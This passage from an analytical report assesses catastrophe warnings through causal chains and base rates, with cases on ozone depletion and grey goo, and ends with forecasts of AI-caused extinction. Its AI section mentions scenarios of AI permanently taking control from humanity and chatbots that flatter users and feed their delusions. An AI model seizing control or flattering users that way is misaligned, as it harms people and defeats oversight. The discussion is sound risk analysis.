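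The no alternatives argument works best in fields with a record of success. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, so they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find signs of it, and in 2012 it did. They were much less confident in any particular version of the mechanism. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the argument has a significant effect only if people choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary starting probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. That is a fair defence of particle physics, but forecasts of technological catastrophe have no comparable record, so the lack of a counter-scenario supports them much less.

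It also matters who has been looking for a counter-scenario, and for how long. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the chance of an undiscovered rival theory depends on things like how scientific communities are organised and how much time has passed. If the only people looking for a safe outcome belong to the group that gave the warning, or if they started only recently, their failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

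### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that when scientists search for alternative explanations, they usually miss some. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often rely on eliminative inference, ruling out every explanation but one and accepting what is left, which works only if the true explanation was on the list. According to Stanford, past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fit the evidence available at the time about as well as their own. He infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking such theories too.

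Philosophers had long known that unknown rivals were possible in principle. According to *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (2021), they usually treated this possibility like that of an evil demon deceiving us about everything, which nobody can rule out but which needn't affect anyone's view of science. Stanford added an argument from history that such rivals have been common.

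Stanford's main evidence comes from three nineteenth-century theories of heredity, by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. In a review of Stanford's book, Votsis objects that three theories are too few to support a conclusion about all of science. He also thinks Stanford's standard for a rival theory is too low. Two theories can be equally well supported because there is hardly any evidence for either, and Votsis doesn't think that makes them serious rivals.

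Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends a narrower version. If one of five people in a remote manor house must have committed a murder, and four have alibis, the detective can safely accuse the fifth. Stanford agrees that elimination works there, because the list of suspects is complete. Problems arise with subjects far from ordinary experience, such as the remote history of the Earth, where nobody can say how many possibilities the list should include.

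Magnus adds that an idea people later accept wasn't necessarily a serious possibility earlier. In 1785 no observation could have distinguished Newton's mechanics from Einstein's special relativity, because astronomers and engineers had measured only slow-moving objects. If somebody had proposed relativity then, physicists would still have been right to set it aside. Likewise, the mere possibility that someone will one day think of a way to save the harvests is a poor reason to ignore the toxicologist.

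Stanford's argument applies most strongly to predictions made by elimination. "Farmers can't replant, governments can't act in time, and nobody can clean the soil, so harvests will fail" is only as good as its list of remedies. The argument applies much less to a measured effect of the residue on crops. Reassurances can also depend on elimination, as when a manufacturer rules out four ways its product could cause disaster and calls it safe. The correction in both cases is to assign more probability to a catch-all for unlisted possibilities, particularly when the technology is unlike anything people have used before.

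### Safe stories that are too easy to invent

If a sceptic can easily write stories in which a technology proves safe, the warning against it may have a real weakness. A good writer could compose a coherent disaster for a harmless product about as easily as for a dangerous one, so coherence alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A warning with no other support therefore leaves the listener's estimate of the risk at the base rate. An equally coherent story with a happy ending quickly demonstrates this, but it does not weaken evidence from field trials.

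But a safe story is also a causal chain. Suppose harvests will survive because farmers notice the damage early, report it honestly, find another product and wait for the soil to recover. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, all four happen only 41% of the time. A sceptic who dismisses the toxicologist's chain because it is long can't rely on this one. The toxicologist also gains little by refuting it, because harvests survive if every route to ruin fails at some necessary step, and that could happen in many other ways.

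Counting the counter-scenarios doesn't help either. Scott Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, the ship might be an empty wreck, or the aliens might kill everybody. Someone who lists 100 possibilities could conclude that the last has a 1% chance, and someone who lists more than 200 could get it below 0.5%. Alexander objects that the items on such a list aren't equally likely or equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more futures than a story about one religious ritual involving gingerbread.

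The starship comes from Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 reply to Cowen's essay on AI and other existential threats. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press when it was new, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is fairly unlikely. Alexander considered this an example of the safe uncertainty fallacy, his name for reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine.

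Alexander considers two other ways to rescue the argument. The first is that few things have ever threatened to kill everybody, so the base rate is low. A hundred or so major inventions have failed to wipe out humanity, but he points to a different reference class, the dozen or so times in human evolution when, on his account, a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor and the predecessor died out. The second is that a danger should be treated as zero until somebody proves it. He compares this with early reassurances that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

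Cowen replied on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that Alexander had grossly misrepresented him (*Thursday assorted links*, 2023). He has a point, since his essay doesn't say that everything will be fine. In it he predicts a high absolute quantity of bad disruption, supports work on making AI safer, and mentions that he has funded some. His main claim is that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so we must choose among several uncertain futures, none of them safe. He complains that Alexander ignored this, along with competition from China and the possibility that people can't make AI much safer until they have seen more of it. These arguments concern what to do about the danger, not how likely it is.

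He also suspects that long discussions about the future tend towards pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe while it is hard to see in advance how a complicated society will hold together. This is the best part of his case, because it explains why the list of known outcomes might lean towards disaster. An assessor could respond by giving more probability to the catch-all and expecting much of it to consist of undramatic ways of coping.

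Cowen's appeal to Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that people can't express as a probability, is less convincing. If the future of AI is uncertain in that sense, he can't consistently call extinction "a distant possibility", because "distant" is a judgement of probability. Alexander asks him whether it means 33%, 5% or 1%. It is also unclear why extinction should count as one specific scenario, since many different events could lead to it, just as many could lead to a good outcome. Saying that each event is unlikely doesn't establish how likely extinction is overall.

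Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance has a similar fault. He would give 50% to any statement he knew nothing about. If he applied this rule to each of three claims, that the starship's crew are traders, missionaries or killers, the probabilities would add up to 150%, although he meant the claims as alternatives. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, another reply to Cowen, has a better description of the effect of uncertainty. Becoming radically uncertain about the safety of AI would make an optimist more pessimistic and a pessimist more optimistic. Cowen's argument is therefore a reasonable reply to someone who is 95% sure of disaster, but it should not reassure someone who had put the chance at 1%.

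### Don't worry, it can't happen

Some people offering reassurance go further and say that a necessary step is impossible. In 1940 Scientific American published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article by J. Harrington about the fear that uranium experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. An explosion requires each round of splitting to cause a bigger one. French physicists had tried to start such a reaction in a large mass of uranium under water and found that the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms, so the reaction died out.

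The physicists cautioned that this might be true only of their own experiment, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. The United States began its atomic bomb project two years later and used the bomb against Japan in 1945. The samples at Columbia never exploded, but the reassurance was wrong about what people could do with uranium.

Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers behind *Probing the Improbable*, discusses the article in a blog post that borrows its title, *Don't Worry*. He argues that solid evidence against something under known conditions shows that it won't happen under others only if at least one of three things is true:

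- People can't change the conditions.
- The result extends smoothly to other conditions.
- The impossibility is relevant to the risk.

The wording is a little loose, since the last item can't be enough by itself. Even a firmly established impossibility isn't reassuring if it has nothing to do with the risk. It is safer to always require relevance and one of the other two.

The argument against chain reactions failed on both counts. Engineers could change the conditions and build a reactor by adding a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. The argument also didn't extend to other materials, because fast neutrons can sustain a chain reaction in some isotopes, such as the plutonium in one of the 1945 bombs. Sandberg concludes that the natural state of something is a poor guide to what technology can make of it. His example of an irrelevant objection is that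 AI systems will always make things up. That may be true, but people also make things up and can still be dangerous.

Sandberg's conditions don't discredit every claim of impossibility. Elsewhere on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mentions perpetual motion machines, which people correctly called impossible. That claim holds up because no inventor can get around the conservation of energy. Physicists have tested that law under an enormous range of conditions, whereas the French result came from one arrangement of uranium and water.

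A reader in 1940 might have taken "very likely true in general" to mean 90%. That would leave a 10% chance that somebody could sustain a chain reaction, and the rest of the calculation should have used 10% instead of zero. The sensible next step was to ask what would slow the neutrons down and whether anyone was working on it.

### Questions to put to a counter-scenario

Suppose the pesticide's manufacturer replies to the toxicologist that soil bacteria digest the residue within two weeks, and cites a laboratory test in warm, damp soil. These questions help to decide how much the reply should change:

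1. Which step does it deny? It denies that the residue persists. If it is true, the main chain fails, but the residue could still kill pollinating insects during those two weeks.
2. Was it already counted? The toxicologist should look up why she gave persistence 70%. If she relied on the same laboratory test, she has nothing to change. If she had never heard of the bacteria, she should lower the figure.
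3. Does it deny the harm or add a benefit? This reply denies the harm. Had the manufacturer said instead that the pesticide prevents a worse famine, the 17% would stand, and the argument would be about whether to use the product.
4. What else has to go right? The bacteria have to be present in most farmland, stay active in winter and survive repeated spraying. Each condition needs its own probability, as a step towards ruin would.
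5. Could somebody change the conditions? Farmers in cold, dry regions will change them just by using the product, so the test can't justify a figure near zero for the whole world.
6. What would we observe if it were true? Soil from sprayed fields, including cold ones, should contain almost no residue after a month. If the toxicologist finds plenty of it in Canada the following spring, the manufacturer's story has failed there. If she finds none anywhere, she should lower her estimate a good deal further than the story alone could justify.

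## Two completed cases: ozone depletion and self-replicating nanomachines

The toxicologist's pesticide is hypothetical, so no outcome can show whether anyone judged its danger well. Two real warnings provide a harder test of judgment. In 1974 two chemists argued that gases from spray cans would destroy part of the ozone layer. In 1986 an engineer described how tiny self-copying machines could consume the living world. Both arguments relied on several steps that were unconfirmed at the time. Anyone who assigns probabilities to them today knows what happened next, so it is more honest to give wide ranges than single figures.

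### The ozone warning in 1974

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 km up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that hardly react with anything, so manufacturers put them in spray cans and refrigerators. The British scientist James Lovelock found one of them in the air all the way from Britain to Antarctica, and wrote in 1973 that such gases posed no conceivable hazard.

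Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up. The amount in the air roughly matched everything that industry had ever produced, so nothing seemed to be removing them quickly. They barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere doesn't break them up. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last 40 to 150 years. In that time they would drift up to between 20 and 40 km, where harsher ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine atoms. Two reactions would follow:

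Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. The two chemists expected that if production continued at the 1972 rate, CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as a fleet of high-flying aircraft might release nitric oxide molecules. Other researchers had estimated that the aircraft would destroy 6% of the ozone, and the chlorine reactions looked considerably more efficient. The gases also take years to rise, so any damage would keep growing for some time after people noticed it and cut production.

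Molina and Rowland's paper didn't mention skin cancer, but other scientists had already connected it to ozone loss during the dispute over supersonic airliners. One version of the warning that someone could check against the outcome is that if factories keep making CFCs at the 1972 rate, the world will lose at least 5% of its ozone within a century, and more people will get skin cancer. The ranges in the table are illustrative, and each applies only if the earlier links in the argument hold.

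| Link | Evidence in 1974 | Later test | Range in 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs survive for decades in the lower atmosphere | Amounts in the air matched past production | Air monitoring through the 1970s | 90–99% |
| They rise into the stratosphere | Air mixes slowly upwards | Balloon samples, 1975 | 90–99% |
| Ultraviolet light frees their chlorine | Laboratory measurements of the light they absorb | Balloons found less CFC higher up, as predicted, 1975 | 95–99% |
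| The chlorine destroys at least 5% of the ozone | Laboratory reaction rates and a simple model | Balloons found ClO in 1976; large ozone losses reported in 1985 | 30–85% |
| More ultraviolet light reaches the ground | Ozone's absorption of light was well known | Instruments in Antarctica, from the late 1980s | 90–99% |
| More people get skin cancer | The disease is commoner among pale people in sunny places | Only over several decades | 80–98% |

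The chain rule gives an overall probability between 17% and 80%. Most of that spread comes from the fourth link, since the other five alone give 55% to 94%. The fourth link needed the most research and was the one researchers argued about for the next decade.

The record of past warnings would have helped little in judging the ozone warning, even if someone had already compiled it. The starting probability would have been near Mazur's 58% if the warning was classed as a health warning, but near 4% if it was classed as a forecast of environmental catastrophe. Mazur's two hallmarks also give conflicting results. The warning came from ordinary research at a recognised university, which counts in its favour, but the aircraft dispute had already put ozone in the news, which counts against it.

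An assessor also needed a catch-all for factors the argument left out. One good reason, which Molina and Rowland gave themselves, was that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on particles in the stratosphere.

### What the critics proposed

Sea salt and most volcanic chlorine dissolve in water, and rain removes them before they reach the stratosphere. Some critics said that volcanoes and sea spray put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs do, but this would make the industry's share unimportant only if that chlorine reached the stratosphere. In the 1990s satellite instruments also measured hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere, where it has almost no natural source. The amount confirmed that CFCs were the main source of the chlorine too.

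Others hoped that soil, the oceans or some unknown process was absorbing the gases. Molina and Rowland had already partly answered this by using production records and measured concentrations to show that one of the two main CFCs lasted more than 10 years and the other more than 30. Enough of the gases would therefore reach the stratosphere to matter, even if another process also removed them. Scientists now put the two lifetimes at about 50 and 100 years, well above those minimums.

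The best counter-scenario came from Rowland and Molina themselves. In 1976 they reported that chlorine nitrate, which forms when ClO reacts with nitrogen dioxide, lasted longer than chemists had thought. Chlorine can't attack ozone while it is locked up in this compound. The US National Academy of Sciences delayed a report to account for the discovery, then estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7%. As chemists measured more reaction rates, the academy's estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9% in 1982 and between 2 and 4% in 1984. Somebody using the 5% wording would have had good reason to lower their probability for the fourth link in 1984, just before the worst news, the 1985 report of the Antarctic ozone hole.

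Companies also pointed out that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. This was true but almost worthless as evidence, because the models predicted a loss of only about 1% by the late 1970s, which natural variation could easily hide. Measurements would have shown no clear loss whether the warning was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. In 1978, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, the American government banned CFCs from most spray cans. Pump sprays and other propellants were cheap, so the action threshold was low, and even a 17% chance of the harm would probably have justified the ban. Refrigerators were a harder case because nobody yet had a good substitute for the CFCs in them.

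### The hole over Antarctica

British scientists had measured ozone in Antarctica since 1957–58. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, they discovered in 1985 that spring values had been dropping steadily since the mid-1970s. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that recent models had predicted only small changes for at least the next decade. Those models simulated a single column of air at 30° north, and people had accepted the results as global by default. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues noted in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that spring ozone at one station, Halley Bay, had fallen by about 30%. Ozone did not decline this way in other seasons.

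The chemistry in the original warning could not explain the ozone loss over Antarctica, which was about 0.6% a day in September. For chlorine to destroy ozone that fast, nearly all of it would have to be in its active forms, with almost no interference from nitrogen oxides. But the known reactions between gases kept most of it in inactive forms.

Solomon and colleagues proposed that the missing chemistry took place on cloud particles, where hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate could react with each other and release chlorine. Both compounds had seemed to store chlorine safely. Chlorine nitrate, the basis for the best counter-scenario of 1976, was therefore part of the explanation for the worst losses.

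There were rival explanations. Bowman (1986) found signs in satellite data that changes in stratospheric circulation had contributed to the decline. Other researchers suspected that solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides higher up, which then sank into the ozone layer and destroyed ozone. These theories made different predictions about the air inside the hole. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into it from Punta Arenas in Chile and measured about a hundred times the usual amount of ClO, with ozone falling sharply where ClO rose, and very little nitrogen oxide. These measurements ruled out the solar explanation and showed that chlorine was the main cause, although circulation still affects how large the hole grows each year.

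The original chain was therefore right about the cause but wrong about where the effect would be greatest. Molina and Rowland expected most of the CFCs to break up at altitudes between 25 and 35 km, and they averaged their calculations over the whole globe. The worst loss appeared below about 20 km, over Antarctica, for a few weeks each spring. It involved reactions on ice and acid particles, which their calculations had left out. Checking each link in the chain could not have revealed this, because the chain did not include those reactions. An assessor would have been least surprised if they had kept a generous catch-all for missing steps and remembered that those steps could increase the harm as well as reduce it.

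### The treaty and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the gases, on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Every country has since ratified the treaty, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the WMO, the UN's weather agency.

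The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris, and leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the American government's atmospheric research agency.

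In 2026 the ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. One of the scientists involved estimates that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says that ozone inside the hole was less depleted than in the worst years. The size of the hole in a single year is therefore poor evidence that the treaty has failed or, as with the small hole of 2025, that the problem is over.

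As with any averted harm, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. But the evidence here is unusually good, because chemists understand the reactions and can model them. In 2009 a group led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two thirds by 2065.

The last link, skin cancer, is the hardest to check. Cases have risen in many countries, but people also changed how much they sunbathe, and the disease can take decades to develop. In 1996, a Dutch group led by Harry Slaper used a model to estimate that unlimited CFC production would have quadrupled the number of cases by 2100, while the amended treaty would limit the increase to a peak of about 10% around 2060. Nobody has isolated the effect of ozone depletion in cancer records.

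### The grey goo warning

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. An assembler that could build anything could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, the population would have doubled 36 times, to more than 68 billion. In less than two days, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw materials long before.

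Drexler then asked what would happen if self-replicating machines could feed on the natural world. Artificial bacteria might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. He mentioned it in a book that was largely enthusiastic about the technology, and he wanted people to prepare for the danger.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He worried about genetic engineering and robots as well as nanotechnology, because each might produce something dangerous that could copy itself. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

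Neither of them gave a date for the disaster, so a scorer has to choose one, such as 50 years after Drexler's book came out. The illustrative ranges are again conditional on the earlier links holding.

| Link | Demonstrated by 2026? | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a general-purpose assembler | No | 5–50% |
| It can make a complete copy of itself | No | 20–80% |
| It can do so outdoors, on natural materials and energy | No | 2–40% |
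| It escapes, or somebody releases it | No | 10–60% |
| It spreads faster than living things and human defences can stop it | No | 5–50% |

Multiplying the low figures gives one in a million, and multiplying the high ones gives about 5%. The high result is 48,000 times the low one, compared with less than five times for ozone.

There was some evidence for the individual links, but it was indirect. In 1989 IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which showed that people can position single atoms. That is far from building a machine that builds machines. Drexler's strongest evidence was that bacteria already copy themselves using molecular machinery. This shows that physics allows such copying, which makes the second link more plausible. But bacteria also make the last link less plausible, because they have existed for billions of years without consuming everything.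 They run short of food and energy, and other organisms eat them.

### How the objections to grey goo fared

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that the first link was impossible. The fingers on an assembler's arms would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to control all the atoms around a reaction and too sticky to let go of those they picked up. Drexler replied that his design didn't need such fingers, and that enzymes already assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only certain kinds of material. Smalley showed that one kind of assembler would probably fail, but other designs might avoid the problem, much as a moderator got around the French result with uranium. His objection is therefore a good reason to lower the probability of the first link, but not to zero.

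Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, assumed the machines could be built and in 2000 calculated how much heat they would give off. Replicators that consumed the biosphere quickly would become hot enough for people to detect them early. A swarm slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need around 20 months to finish, which leaves time for a response. His calculation weakens only the last link in the argument for harm, and only if somebody has a response ready.

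In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future, and noted that engineers didn't know how to make a self-sufficient one at any size. Fear of such machines had attracted the headlines, but the products that companies were starting to sell had little to do with them. The two academies were more concerned about ordinary nanoparticles, some of which might be toxic if inhaled, and recommended avoiding their release into the environment until scientists knew more.

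Drexler also changed his mind about the main danger. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. A desktop factory could make the same products from prepared chemicals. It would be fixed in one place and unable to survive in the wild. This counter-scenario makes the third link much less likely, because nobody would build the dangerous feature by accident. Phoenix and Drexler still thought somebody could build a runaway replicator on purpose, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to. They wanted governments to ban such machines, but they worried more about other weapons the technology would make possible.

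### Whether grey goo was a false alarm

No grey goo has appeared, and prevention had little to do with that. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published guidelines against replicators that could survive in the wild, but no laboratory was close to making one. The grey goo warning looks like a false alarm under the strict definition.

But Drexler's warning was conditional on people having assemblers, and they still don't. A warning that a planned bridge could collapse isn't false just because nobody has built the bridge. The fair code for Drexler's warning is "undecided", and it may stay that way permanently.

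Joy's claim that the danger called for abandoning whole fields of research did not depend on assemblers already existing. The claim looks weak a quarter of a century later, because nobody has built a self-replicating assembler and halting the research would have sacrificed a great deal for little gain in safety. Anyone who took the essay to mean that disaster was near was also mistaken. But a researcher who records only one verdict for grey goo cannot separate these errors from the conditional warning that assemblers would be dangerous if they were built. A sceptic who lists grey goo among the failed prophecies overlooks that condition.

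The worry about something that copies itself and has no natural enemies has come up again in biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life and which might therefore escape immune systems and predators. Nobody has built mirror bacteria either. If somebody did and the warning proved right, Drexler would have been partly right about the danger, though wrong about the machine.

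### Links that people can test one at a time

| | Ozone | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the chain | 6 | 5 |
| Separate tests | Three links tested by 1976, and part of a fourth | No direct test of any link |
| Early measurable signs | CFCs building up in the air, by 1973 | None |
| Unbuilt technology | None; factories made about 0.8 million tonnes in 1972 | The assembler |
| Estimate from the chain | 17–80% | 0.0001–5% |

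The causal chain for ozone depletion was slightly longer than the one for nanomachines, but it came true, so length didn't help distinguish the two cases. The useful difference was that chemists could check the ozone links without waiting for the harm. They could send up balloons to look for CFCs and ClO years before anyone could measure a loss of ozone. Either test could have refuted the warning. If the balloons had found no CFCs in the stratosphere, it would have been refuted by the end of 1975.

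Passing such tests is evidence for a chain because false chains often fail them. Suppose that 80% of false chains have a fault in a link that researchers test, and that the tests detect 90% of those faults. Then 28% of false chains pass, compared with perhaps 95% of true ones, so passing multiplies the odds that a chain is true by about 3.4. If nobody can test a chain, going unrefuted for years is not evidence that it is true.

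It also matters whether the links can be studied separately. Each link in the grey goo argument requires the one before it, so until somebody builds an assembler there is nothing to release and no spread to measure. Ozone researchers could study skin cancer in Australia, chlorine in a flask and CFCs over the Atlantic at the same time. A person who gives a warning can sometimes divide the argument in this way, at the points where someone could run an experiment.

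If a causal chain can be tested, there is reason to trust that its errors will be corrected, but it may still be wrong. The warning about high-flying aircraft had much the same structure as the one about CFCs, and chemists could test its links too. Within a few years, new reaction rates had changed the predicted ozone loss to a slight gain, and later ones changed it back to a loss. A chain that lacks tests may still be true, but the estimate is very uncertain, so it has to rely more on the track record of similar warnings.

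### The limits of two chosen cases

The ozone case refutes the claims that a speculative story with half a dozen steps never comes true and that people should always wait for visible harm before they act. The grey goo case shows that a coherent story from a capable engineer can hold public attention for years without any of its steps being demonstrated.

Two cases can't show how often testable chains turn out to be right. This report compares them because they are famous and differ so clearly, and a different pair could have supported a different lesson. The warning about saccharin, for example, was false even though it rested on a testable chain with a laboratory result at its centre. The ozone and nanomachine cases also differ in ways unrelated to testing. The ozone warning concerned a product already on sale, made by a few large companies that were able to replace it, while the nanomachine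 warning concerned a machine that may never exist.

To find out whether testable links distinguish the better warnings, a researcher would have to apply the rules for a fair count to a few dozen old warnings and record which links scientists could have tested in the first five years. The researcher should leave out the ozone case, since the idea came from it.

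## An open case: artificial intelligence

The warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or permanently take control away from people, can be tested only in part. Researchers can observe how today's systems behave, but nobody can safely test the last steps it predicts. The warning is therefore less testable than the ozone argument, much of which chemists could test before anyone measured a loss, but more testable than the argument about grey goo, where nobody has yet tested any step.

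A warning that something "could" happen is compatible with any outcome. People who have put a probability on an AI catastrophe have defined it differently, so an estimate under one definition can't refute an estimate under another. Participants in a large forecasting tournament estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, which might leave billions of people alive.

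The choice of reference class matters as much here as it did for the pesticide. Lewis and other sceptics treat the warning as one more forecast of catastrophe, which gives a starting probability of 2% or 0.04%, depending on the prior. A narrower class, of earlier warnings about AI alone, is small and mixed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, discuss two examples in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They think AI hasn't manipulated elections, although many people expected it to. They also say that most observers were surprised by chatbots that flatter their users and feed their delusions. One apparent false alarm and one largely missed hazard are too few cases to give a rate.

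### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the institute also tried rewarding participants who correctly predicted one another's answers.

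The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives those for AI. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
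| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

Much of the disagreement concerned base rates. Participants with low estimates tended to start from the fact that nothing has wiped out humanity so far, and from the practical difficulty of killing everybody. Those with high estimates tended to start from the technology and ask what machines more capable than people would do. Humanity has never faced such machines, so its past survival is weak evidence about whether it would survive them.

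The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the dispute. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The sceptics gave great weight to how slowly the world usually changes, but the concerned group thought this record was a poor guide once machines could outperform people. The estimates were much closer, at about 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, so much of the dispute was about how soon the harm might come.

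Both medians in the tournament may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in arguments about extinction. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-term questions, which may be poor preparation for predicting the rest of the century.

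The format of the question can also greatly affect the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect. Nobody has measured how much less, so the 0.38% estimate is not reliable to two decimal places.

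### Who predicted AI progress better

The tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. For this result and three other tests of AI, experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

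The ratio of the two groups' probabilities was between about 2 and 4 on each of the four tests. The tests aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them. Treating the results as one surprise with a ratio of about 3 is therefore more accurate than multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 and would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

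The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps the experts expected every technology to improve quickly, and only AI did. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

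Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule of always predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It has the same weakness as the rock in Alexander's essay, since it would be right about human extinction every year until it happened.

Someone who thought extinction unlikely *because* AI would progress slowly should now raise their estimate. But faster progress may not change the estimate much for someone who had other reasons. Suppose a forecaster gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it did. The overall risk would be 0.38%, which is the superforecasters' figure. If the forecaster became certain that advanced AI was coming, the risk would double to 0.76%, still a quarter of the experts' figure. The rest of the gap is about what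 happens after such systems exist, which mathematics tests don't measure.

The tournament's own data support this. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A forecaster can also be good at one kind of prediction and bad at another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent AI forecaster, wrote an essay in 2021 about the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but he has conceded to them that his predictions about society were mostly wrong. More of the tournament's questions will be answered in 2030, but the answers will mainly test views about the early part of the causal argument.

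### Carlsmith's six premises

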